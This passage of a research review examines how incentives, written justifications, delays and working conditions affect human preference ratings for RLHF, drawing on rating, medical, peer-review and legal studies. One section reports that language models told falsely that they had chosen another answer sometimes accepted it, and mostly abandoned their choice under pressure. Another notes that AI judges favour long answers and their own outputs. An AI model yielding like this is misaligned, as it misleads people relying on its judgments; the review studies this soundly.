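*ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilot studies in which people answered questions while talking to a chatbot. In the first, 100 people earned nothing extra for correct answers. In the second, people earned $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30, on top of a $5.00 fee. Conversations were slightly longer with the bonus, but the results changed little. Other differences between the two groups could have hidden an effect of the bonus or created the appearance of one. The task also differed from preference rating, in which people compare two existing answers.

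*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had enough time for a task with people who did not. Those with enough time were better at judging whether information was relevant and trustworthy, and which side it supported. Like the online puzzle experiment, this result supports removing tight deadlines rather than adding delays.

Other changes to a task can shift ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people and redesigning the interface changed which of two sequences of actions they said they preferred. The aim was to make people's choices fit the formula developers use to model them, which doesn't necessarily make the choices more accurate.

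### Three raters who agree

The best-known collection of ratings with written reasons is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which contractors hired through the data company Scale AI compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for differences.

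Three to five people rated most pairs. The combined scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three ratings were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

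The filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Much of that increase is automatic, because discarding the people who disagree raises agreement among the rest. Filtering can also discard the people who are right. Suppose five raters judge the train pair. Three like the layout of the wrong answer and give it 1, 2 and 2, while two do the sum and give −3 each. The average of all five is −0.2, which rounds to zero, so the pair would drop out as disputed. The three closest ratings average 1.67, so filtering keeps the pair and marks the wrong answer as better.

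Raters also preferred the second answer more often than the first, by 41.6% to 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured the answer they read last. Before comparing the answers, raters scored them for helpfulness and favoured the second by about the same amount, so stating and justifying a preference did not remove the difference.

### What a reward model learned from the reasons

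Wang and colleagues used the data to train several reward models, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model. Some learned to write a comparison of two answers, as the raters had, and then name the better one. Another learned to name the better answer without explanation. The usual kind of reward model learned to score each answer. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one counts as correct.

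| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Reasons, then a choice | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| A choice only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| A score for each answer | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The written reasons did not help overall. The model trained on them did slightly better on the hard chat questions, which were the most similar to its training data, and clearly worse on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn without explanations why one answer is better, and that this may work better than imitating people's explanations. They add that the dataset is small and the reasons free-form, so more structured reasons might be more useful.

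This comparison tests whether the text of the reasons helps a model. It can't show whether writing reasons led raters to choose better, because every rater had to write them. If the requirement made raters more careful, the model trained only on their choices also benefited.

On the hard chat questions, models trained on three earlier datasets got no more than 60% right, while one trained on this project's helpfulness scores got over 80%. The justification may not explain this gap, because the projects also differed in their raters, instructions and answers being compared. To isolate its effect, Wang and colleagues would have needed a second group, drawn from the same contractors, to rate the same pairs without writing anything.

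The effect on length is also unclear. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with their best reward model, its answers grew by 27% with one training method, from an average of 1,729 characters to 2,200, and by 7% with another. They think the extra text is useful, because the answers also scored much higher on a test that adjusts for length. But an AI judge marks that test, and they warn that the judge may not be able to assess answers from the strongest models properly.

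### Defending an answer they had rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters' written reasons reveal why they chose as they did, using a method that psychologists had earlier used with photographs of faces. Fifty people on Prolific read pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choice on the next page. For four pairs per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice.

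Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. When the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw one that described Lucifer as a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate". Other people wrote justifications too vague to tie to either answer, and some gave reasons that matched their original choice without mentioning the swap. Justifications for swapped answers were about as long as the others and took about as much time to write, so a reviewer could not have picked them out by length or writing time.

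Some people may have noticed the swaps without saying so at the time. Two-fifths showed some awareness of them, including nine who described the swapping afterwards but had not objected to any particular swap. The page also hid the other answer and its label, whereas an ordinary rating form shows both answers. The experiment therefore probably overstates how easily raters lose track of what they chose.

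The swap shows that people can write a plausible reason for an answer they had just rejected. A justification that praises an answer's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rater checked it. Because the swap came after the choice, it doesn't show whether the choice itself was good. Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose an answer. This is reasonable, given how much the timing of a justification mattered in the accountability experiments, but Wu did not test it.

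### How careless labels can favour length

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. He reversed a random share of the labels in a large public preference dataset and trained models on the result. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers shrank faster, and had halved once about 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

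In the model with two weights, random reversals shrink the credit for quality and salience together, so length should not come to matter more relative to quality. In Wu's experiment it apparently did, since the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were reversed. Labels reversed half the time contain no information, so the scoring model's preference for long answers must have come from something else, perhaps the language model it started as or chance in the training.

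That is an extreme case, and Wu used different measures of correlation for the two figures, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if the effect also occurs when the ratings contain fewer mistakes, an aid that only made raters less careless could still reduce the reward model's bias towards length. A developer could check this cheaply by training one reward model on careful ratings and another on careless ratings of the same pairs.

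### How raters read two answers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded what raters did before they chose between two answers. The text was blurred, and raters moved the cursor over the words to reveal them. Three of the 300 raters judged each of the 1,000 pairs. On average, the question had 84 words, the chosen answer had 142 and the rejected one had 130.

Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly in the later parts. Skipping is understandable when an answer is bad from the start, but risky when the mistake comes late, as with the arrival time in the conclusion of the long train answer. The researchers suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer. Nobody has shown in this setting that such questions improve the ratings, but unlike a locked button,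 they target the text that raters skip.

Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they later chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. When they reread anything, they usually looked at the chosen answer last. The researchers interpret this as a final check of that answer. If so, raters who have to wait may spend the extra seconds confirming the choice they have already made instead of looking for a reason to change it.

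Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, but less likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. They also read faster, spending 315 milliseconds per word compared with 338 for raters who disagreed. The share of words they read made no difference to agreement. Answers of similar quality probably take longer to compare and also cause more disagreement. As in the puzzle experiment, timing records alone can't show whether taking longer changes the quality of a rating.

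Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters matched the dataset's existing labels 59% of the time. Wu's participants, who rated pairs from the same collection and had to justify their choices in writing, matched them 56% of the time. When the dataset's creators compared their own judgments with those of their raters, they agreed 63% of the time. The pairs and instructions differed, so these percentages don't show which method is better. Still, neither revealing the text with a cursor nor writing reasons produced notably high agreement with the existing labels.

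### When a rater has no settled opinion

Raters who read more carefully still can't report a preference they don't have. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places ratings on a scale from non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because somebody asked, through preferences they construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind, to settled opinions.

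They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a settled opinion. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of presentation, or compare her ratings of different items that involve the same value. If her opinion is settled, her ratings should be consistent in all four tests. The tests can't detect a rater who consistently misreads the instructions, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

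Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repeat test to PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer at least 15 points differently, and sorted them by the likely cause:

- **No real opinion (25 cases).** One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- **A preference constructed on the spot (14 cases).** A chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person scored this 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
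- **A failure of measurement (4 cases).** A chatbot merely repeated the user's message, and someone gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they had not read it the first time.
- **A genuine but unsettled opinion (1 case).** Someone gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

These proportions describe only ratings that had already failed the test, so they don't mean that most ratings are empty. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could sensibly have an opinion about. Still, the cases give some idea of how much the aids could achieve. A bonus or a required quotation could plausibly prevent the four failures of measurement, but either seems less likely to produce a stable opinion about a greeting. In the 14 intermediate cases, writing a reason might help the rater form a firm preference, but possibly one based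 on whichever consideration was easiest to put into words, as with the posters.

Inconsistent ratings seem to be common in other studies too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people would be this consistent if they had a favourite in every pair but chose it only 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Slight preferences were so unreliable that the researchers did not use them to test their models.

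### Removing inconsistent raters

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

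The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. Because inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient, the researchers believe inconsistency is more than random error that averages out.

Removing inconsistent raters changed some verdicts in this dataset, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 will rarely contradict herself by more than ten points, while someone who uses the whole scale can do so by much more. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Some verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random, particularly where the vote was close. Ghafouri and colleagues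 acknowledge that they don't know whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

The researchers considered whether raters were inconsistent simply because they weren't paying attention. But the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and neither personal characteristics nor political views predicted it well, so a developer can't easily screen for it in advance. The researchers also say that time pressure encourages snap judgments and that unsettled opinions may become firmer with deliberation. Both claims are reasonable given older research, but the researchers did not vary how much time raters had or how much they were paid.

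Whether to remove such raters also depends on what the developer wants from them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can apply the developer's own standards to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide on behalf of the public how a chatbot should behave. Known-answer questions written by the developer suit raters who apply its standards. If raters represent the public, some disagreement is expected, and the developer has no right answer to pay them for. Removing inconsistent raters would also change whom the group represents. By the same reasoning, aids that help people read carefully are compatible with all three roles, while a bonus for matching the developer's answer suits only some.

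### Tired and distressed raters

The case for incentives, delays and required justifications depends on the assumption that raters would judge well if they thought for long enough, but their working conditions may also affect what they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long periods of stressful work shift raters' preferences, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate and strong emotional support. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters.

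The argument is that raters under the same pressure may shift in the same direction. Suppose 40% of raters prefer a soothing answer to a more accurate one when they are fresh, and 70% do at the end of a draining shift. With half of the ratings from each period, the soothing answer wins with 55%. Hiring more people to work the same shifts would not change the result.

The paper suggests that psychological strain could affect preference ratings if raters encounter distressing material in the answers they compare, or if they move between rating answers and labelling harmful content for the same company. Most public evidence of such strain comes from the labelling of harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare ordinary chatbot answers. A developer could test for the effect by having raters compare some of the same pairs early and late in a shift. Random errors from tiredness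 would make choices less consistent, while the proposed bias would move them towards one kind of answer. If the test showed this bias, a forced delay could make it worse by lengthening the shift, and a break might help more.

### Pay and time

Studies usually report what they paid raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) paid 106 raters on Prolific $12 an hour. The 300 people whose reading the researchers recorded earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. They spent about a third of a second per word on the answers, so two answers of average length took roughly a minute and a half to read. At 30 cents a pair, they earned at most $12 an hour, and less once the tutorial and the questions are included. Some raters in a trial of the interface complained that the cursor slowed them down, and the researchers recommend that anyone who uses the interface adjust the pay.

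Less is known about the contractors who supply AI companies. Wang and colleagues state that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, and lists it on its platform. They also say that workers have a support team, a way to dispute their pay and an anonymous hotline. They do not say how much workers were paid or how long they had for each pair. Their statement is also a satisfied customer's account of its supplier's policy, so it is poor evidence of what the work was like.

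Liu and colleagues, who study known-answer questions, say that developers rely mostly on an honour code or laborious expert checks for quality control. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, an annotation platform, and complained that other workers cheated and were then removed without pay. A single anonymous post can't show how common this is.

The form of payment affects how raters experience delays and required justifications. Suppose a rater earns a flat 30 cents for comparing two responses, which takes a minute and a half. If the developer then requires a justification that takes two more minutes, her pay falls from $12 an hour to about $5. The flat fee gives her a strong incentive to write as little as possible or to have software write the justification for her. Hourly pay avoids the drop in earnings.

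### When a chatbot writes the reason

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better and why. The reply takes seconds and will probably look more careful than what she would write herself. This would defeat the purpose of requiring a justification, though how much harm it does depends on when she asks. None of these studies measured how many raters do this.

If a rater chooses first and uses a chatbot only to write the required explanation, her rating is no worse than it would have been without the requirement, but the developer gets an explanation that has nothing to do with why she chose as she did. Chatbots can defend either answer. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead pressed the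 models to abandon their choice, the typical model did so 91% of the time. A rater who tells a chatbot that she prefers a long answer about ibuprofen could easily get a fluent paragraph in its favour.

If a rater consults a chatbot before choosing, it may change her rating. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written arguments for and against an answer shifted people's ratings of how plausible it was. In a study of time constraints, people who had enough time and could use a chatbot throughout scored 34% on judging whether information was trustworthy, compared with 44% for people who had no chatbot. These differences were modest, and the researchers advise caution about them.

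A chatbot might well answer the aspirin question correctly, and consulting it would then improve the rating. But it also has its own preferences. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour long answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. In the paper's own tests of creative writing, AI judges strongly favoured the output of models that reason before they write. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their ratings will reflect its preferences and agree more closely than independent human ratings would.

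Reviewing justifications may not catch raters who have a chatbot write them, since a reviewer who rewards thorough explanations will reward the chatbot's. Requiring a quotation doesn't prevent this either, because chatbots can copy out sentences too. A developer could include some pairs that popular chatbots are known to get wrong but that a careful person can check. Raters who repeatedly make the chatbot's mistake, and give reasons that resemble the chatbot's, are probably using it to choose the response as well as to write the justification.

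## Doctors, peer reviewers and other experts

A pharmacist comparing the two answers about ibuprofen already knows that the drug can interfere with aspirin. If she still picks the long answer, she probably skimmed it, so anything that makes her read carefully should help. Researchers have tested required reasons, delays and extra pay on experts, but mostly in their ordinary work, such as treating patients and reviewing papers. Other experiments show how much the length of a text sways experts' judgment of it.

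### A reason in the patient's record

Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds and most bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses. Roughly half of US antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory infections are for conditions that antibiotics don't help, according to Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016).

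In a trial published that year, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tried three ways to change this. Earlier campaigns had mostly taught doctors the guidelines. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that teaching may achieve little if doctors already know them. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, as CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one or more of these interventions, or to none:

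- **Justification.** When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a condition that didn't call for one, the electronic record asked for a written reason. The USC Schaeffer Center explains that this reason then went into the patient's chart.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The electronic record proposed other treatments.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email told clinicians whether they were a "top performer", based on how often they had prescribed antibiotics needlessly.

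In practices with the justification prompt, the rate of needless antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. But MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that it also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that received no intervention. Clinicians may have prescribed less because they knew they were in a trial. After allowing for this fall, Meeker and colleagues credit the prompt with a reduction of 7.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1).

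The emails reduced needless prescribing by 5.2 points and the suggested alternatives reduced it by 5.0, but the interval for the alternatives just included zero. AAFP, the American association of family doctors, takes this as a sign that peer pressure changes behaviour and information alone rarely does. But the two estimates are almost identical, so the trial is weak evidence that the social element made the difference.

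A pilot trial found weaker evidence for the prompt. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), needless prescribing fell by 8.0 points among clinicians who had only the prompt and by 8.6 among those who had no intervention. These groups contained three and four clinicians, so the pilot can't rule out an effect as large as the main trial's. A review of trials on prescribing for children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found more consistent reductions from accountability and feedback than from stand-alone digital tools.

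### Better judgment or fewer visible breaches

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, examined prescribing in the year after the interventions stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates. Needless prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had used the justification prompt, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the comparison group. The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to about two and was no longer statistically significant. Among clinicians who had received the monthly emails, the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3% but was still significantly lower than in the comparison group.

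Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) suggests that the emails led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity, whereas the justifications depended on the prompt. If writing reasons had taught doctors to judge infections better, more of the improvement should have lasted. The prompt may instead have worked by making needless antibiotics more trouble to order, because doctors who ordered one had to type an explanation that colleagues might read, while those who ordered nothing did not. The doctors also knew what those colleagues would want to see, and Lerner and Tetlock would expect them to conform in that situation.

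An extra term in the two-weight formula can represent this:

P(prescribe) = σ(b × benefit of the antibiotic + g × pressure from the patient − c)

Here c is the effort and embarrassment of writing the justification. It lowers prescribing without changing how much weight the doctor gives to the medical benefit or to a patient who insists on a pill, and it disappears when the prompt is removed. A similar burden probably explains why workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to enter a correction.

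The effect may also have faded because the prompt had been reminding doctors of the guidelines as they made each decision, so their judgment improved only while the prompt was in place. Clinics could keep the prompt, as Linder recommends, and a developer could likewise keep requiring a justification on every rating form.

A larger obstacle for developers is that the researchers knew in advance which choice to discourage. The prompt appeared only when a doctor was about to do something the guidelines advise against. A developer collecting ratings doesn't know in advance which answer is better. If she demanded a reason only from raters who chose the longer answer, she would discourage long answers whether or not they were better. The method suits breaches of a clear rule that a program can detect, such as a 600-word answer to a user who asked for one sentence. Even then, people can get around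 the prompt, as a doctor could by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable.

### Slowing down and looking again

Doctors misdiagnose an estimated 10–15% of cases, according to *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. One cause is availability bias, in which a disease comes to mind too easily, for example because the doctor has recently seen a case of it. The recent case attracts the doctor's attention without being evidence about the current patient, much as bold type attracts a rater's attention without making an answer better.

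Researchers disagree about how much such biases matter. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, some blame diagnostic errors on fast, biased reasoning, which more time might prevent, while others blame gaps in knowledge, which more time would not fill. The errors in the train and aspirin pairs differ in the same way.

Slowing doctors down did not help in several studies. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that when Geoffrey Norman and colleagues encouraged trainee doctors to slow down in 2014, the trainees spent more time on each case but were no more accurate. It also describes a trial in which slower conditions without interruptions did not help emergency doctors or trainees, and another in which a slow-down strategy did not help trainees or senior doctors, even with cases written to induce bias. *Diagnostic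 Reboot* describes one such strategy, the mnemonic "SLOW", which made no difference to accuracy.

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, which has done better. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect with that disease but that the patient doesn't have. Next she thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each. Two reviews of methods for improving diagnosis ranked this procedure among the most effective and consistent.

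Suppose a doctor who has seen influenza all week examines a man with a fever, a headache and aching muscles, and immediately thinks of influenza. Given another five minutes, she can go over the same three symptoms and become surer. If she follows Mamede's procedure, she has to write down that he lacks the cough and sore throat she would expect with influenza. When she has to name an alternative, she notices that he returned from Ghana two weeks ago, thinks of malaria and orders a blood test.

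The procedure directs the doctor to evidence that could change her mind. Someone given only extra time may keep confirming their first idea, as raters may do when they reread the answer they favour. An ordinary justification wouldn't necessarily help the doctor either, because fever, headache and aching muscles are good reasons to suspect influenza. The procedure works only if she already knows enough about malaria to recognise it.

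Separate trials, with different doctors and cases, tested reflection and slowing down, so part of the difference in their results may have other causes. A direct test would have one group of doctors fill in the lists and make another group spend the same time on each case without them.

A rating form could copy the procedure fairly closely. The pharmacist would note her first choice, then list each answer's strengths, its weaknesses, and what a good answer would include that it leaves out. The last list covers omissions, which a copied quotation can't show. But filling in the lists would take several minutes per pair, and writing down a first choice might make her reluctant to change it, as a rushed first answer may have done to participants in the online puzzle experiment.

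### $250 for a review

Scientific journals usually pay experts nothing to review papers before publication. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, a journal for intensive care specialists. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal's invitations alternated in two-week blocks between offering $250 for a completed review and offering no money.

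| Outcome | No payment | $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Reviewer accepted | 47.8% | 52.7% |
| Reviewer accepted and sent a review | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| Median time to review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but the difference in completed reviews probably isn't. Part of it arose because reviewers who accepted were more likely to send a review if they expected payment (94%) than if they didn't (88%).

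Most of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews, and the completion rates imply that the offer produced about 31 additional reviews, at more than $1,600 each. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* estimates that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

The equal quality scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Editors scored only 62% of the reviews. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) reproduces the scoring guide, which states that most decent reviews will fall between 71 and 80. Two groups of decent reviews could therefore have the same median even if one group had found more errors. Reviewers were also paid only for finishing the review, so nobody earned more by writing a better one.

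An earlier experiment by Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor at the *Journal of Public Economics* made payment depend on speed. According to *Determinants of prosocial behaviour* (2021), referees who could earn $100 by reporting within four weeks took a median of eight days less than they would have with the deadline alone. The intensive-care reviewers sped up by only one day, though they were already much faster. None of the incentives had much effect on the quality of the reports, according to the Chetty paper's abstract, as quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. Tenured professors responded less to cash than others did, and especially well to social incentives.

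*Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per manuscript, but only if the review arrives on time and editors judge it good enough. Average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. In a pilot with 20 manuscripts, *Fast & Fair peer review*, the editors' assessments indicated that quality had held up. The results show that some experts will work on these terms, but not what the quality condition contributed, because the journal recruited the reviewers in advance and did not assign payment at random.

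### Padded reviews get higher marks

Paying for quality requires someone who can recognise it. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether experts could do so at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They made longer versions of ten reviews of submitted papers by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. These changes added nothing useful but raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

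The researchers then gave 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference, or overseen their review, the paper and one randomly assigned version of one review to judge. The originals averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the padded versions 4.29. If one person who saw the padded version of a review and one who saw the original are picked at random, the padded version has the higher score 64% of the time, counting each tie as half.

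Evaluators also rated four separate qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for coverage most, by 0.83 points, presumably because a review with text in every box looks complete. It also raised the scores for constructive feedback (0.37), support for the reviewer's claims (0.31) and understanding of the paper (0.25). Rating each quality separately therefore didn't stop length from affecting the scores.

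In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people usually rejected the padded answer. Those raters saw the padded and plain versions side by side, whereas each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one version, which may have made the repetition harder to recognise as padding. If so, raters who score answers one at a time are more likely to be misled by padding than raters who compare them. The NeurIPS evaluators' marks also had no consequences, and Goldberg and colleagues note that people might try harder if they did.

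Random error was large too. In a separate set of 24,638 evaluations, the researchers split each score into the quality of the review, the leniency of the evaluator and anything specific to that judgment. Their estimates imply that quality explains only about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores. Even that third may include shared bias, because the model counts anything evaluators agree on as quality, including a preference for long reviews.

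Authors were also biased towards favourable reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs in which the same author had rated one review that recommended acceptance and one that recommended rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar marks from other evaluators. Authors gave the favourable review 1.4 points more on average, over twice the effect of padding. This part of the study was not randomised, but it suggests that expertise doesn't stop people from preferring text that agrees with them. A researcher who rates a chatbot's criticism of her own draft may have the same bias.

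These findings complicate any scheme that pays experts based on other experts' opinions. A reviewer might improve her chances of getting the £220 from *Biology Open* by repeating the abstract. Under the scoring guide at *Critical Care Medicine*, only reviews with a synopsis, broader context and detailed minor comments get the higher marks, and all of these add length.

### Lawyers with and without a scoring sheet

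In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues tested whether experts judge answers better by scoring them item by item or by comparing them directly. The experts were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part unpaid, as a public service. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI development and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour.

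For some tasks, a lawyer chose the better of two answers. For others, she scored each answer separately against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Scoring one answer took a median of 4.73 minutes, while comparing two took 1.92. Yet the answer that the researchers had intended to be better won 66.9% of the direct comparisons and received the higher total score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

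When the researchers combined all the judgments on each task, the direct comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of the three quality levels (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.15 for the scoring sheets. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two answers of different quality received the same points. Yang and colleagues note that other criteria might have worked better.

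The comparison is hard to interpret because the lawyers' preference reversed when the better answer became the shorter one. If length has an equally strong effect in both directions, they would have chosen the better answer 57.0% of the time without that effect, which is close to the 54.2% for scoring sheets. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with the lengths reversed, so direct comparison may be better at detecting legal quality or only more sensitive to length. They acknowledge that the lawyers may have been quicker partly because they relied on shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer.

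The lawyers did not favour longer answers less when they spent more time on a judgment. In direct comparisons, they favoured the intended answer 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. They may have found real merit in the longer answers, and nobody assigned them to work slowly.

Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience chose the intended answer least often, 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with up to three years' experience. The senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, may have good reason to value a concise answer, or may have been less careful. The junior group had only three lawyers and the senior group seven, so the pattern needs testing with more lawyers and with the intended answer as the shorter one.

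### Experts who rate chatbot answers

The experiments with padded reviews and legal answers are the most relevant to preference ratings, because experts in both judged text. Given their results, developers have little reason to assume that specialists ignore length. The trials with doctors and reviewers concern different decisions, and how well their results apply to preference ratings depends on what raters know, who will see their work and whether they learn when they were wrong.

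Experts have an advantage because they already know the subject. The doctors in Meeker's trial knew the guidelines, and doctors who reflect deliberately can draw on what they have studied about a disease. A pharmacist has the same advantage when she rates the aspirin pair, but not when the developer sends her tax questions. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their area, and a rating project must also allow this to benefit from expertise.

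The justification prompt probably had a stronger effect on doctors than it would on a rating platform because doctors had their reputations to consider. Colleagues may read a doctor's explanation in the patient's chart, whereas a contractor's explanation goes to a reviewer she will probably never meet, and she may care mainly about whether it passes. The developer could arrange for another pharmacist to read it and reply, which would be closer to the doctor's situation. Money may have less influence on well-paid specialists than on crowd workers. At the rates Snorkel AI paid its lawyers, $250 is about two hours' work, so a bonus of a few cents per pair would make little difference.

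Feedback is harder to give to raters. Meeker's team could monitor harm from withheld antibiotics by counting patients who returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. A rater seldom learns what happened to the person who asked about ibuprofen. The monthly emails, which had the most lasting effect on prescribing, also depended on guidelines that defined a needless prescription. A developer could send the pharmacist a similar note about how often she missed errors that a panel had confirmed.

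## Whether to buy more ratings or slower ones

If each rating takes longer, a developer gets fewer of them for the same money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks, on the *Cognitive Science* page of its research agenda, whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts once developers account for having less training data. AISI assumes that someone could in principle establish how good each output is, so its question applies more to the train and aspirin pairs than to a choice between two condolence messages.

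AISI also asks whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. It cites research from 2023 and suggests that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, presumably because extra time adds little.

### Five quick ratings or one slow one

The answer depends partly on how often the worse answer is the one that stands out. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation assumes that raters judge independently. A slow rating costs as much as five quick ones. A quick rater is right 65% of the time on ordinary pairs and 40% of the time on misleading pairs, where the worse answer stands out. If p is the chance that one rater is right, the chance that most of five are right is

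10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When five raters vote, the majority is right on 76% of ordinary pairs but only 32% of misleading ones, because voting strengthens whichever view is more common. One slow rater is right on 70% of ordinary pairs and 55% of misleading ones.

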